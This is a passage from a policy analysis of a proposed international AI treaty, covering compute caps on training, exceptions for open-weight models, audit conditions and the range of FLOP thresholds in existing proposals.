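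A treaty's options for controlling open-weight models depend on whether developers have already published the weights. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the training limit they propose by mid-2025. Since many of these have open weights, the draft treaty would let people keep using them but cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By the estimate above, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, could reach that cap in about 73 days. The cap would be much easier to evade than the limit on new models, which the same cluster would need two years to reach.

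Allowing the use of old open models therefore gives up few restrictions that governments could have enforced. An exception for new ones would be a larger concession, but it might help win over China, which promotes open models abroad. How much danger it added would depend on the rest of the package. Under the draft treaty's strict limit, new models would use less computation than many already in circulation, so publishing them would add less danger, at least if algorithms did not improve much.

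Under the conditional treaty, the same exception could do much more harm, because developers could train far larger models after passing an audit. A model might pass an audit with its safeguards in place, but users could remove them after publication. Auditors would need to test what the model could do without safeguards and after further training by a hostile user. A developer whose model failed this stricter test could still offer it through its own service.

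A high enough threshold can also act as an exemption. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate or restrict training above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Governments will find a high threshold easier to accept, especially if it exceeds anything their developers plan to train. To test whether such a package reduces risk, negotiators could list the training runs and model releases each country expects in the next few years, including military ones, and check which the agreement would stop or make safer.
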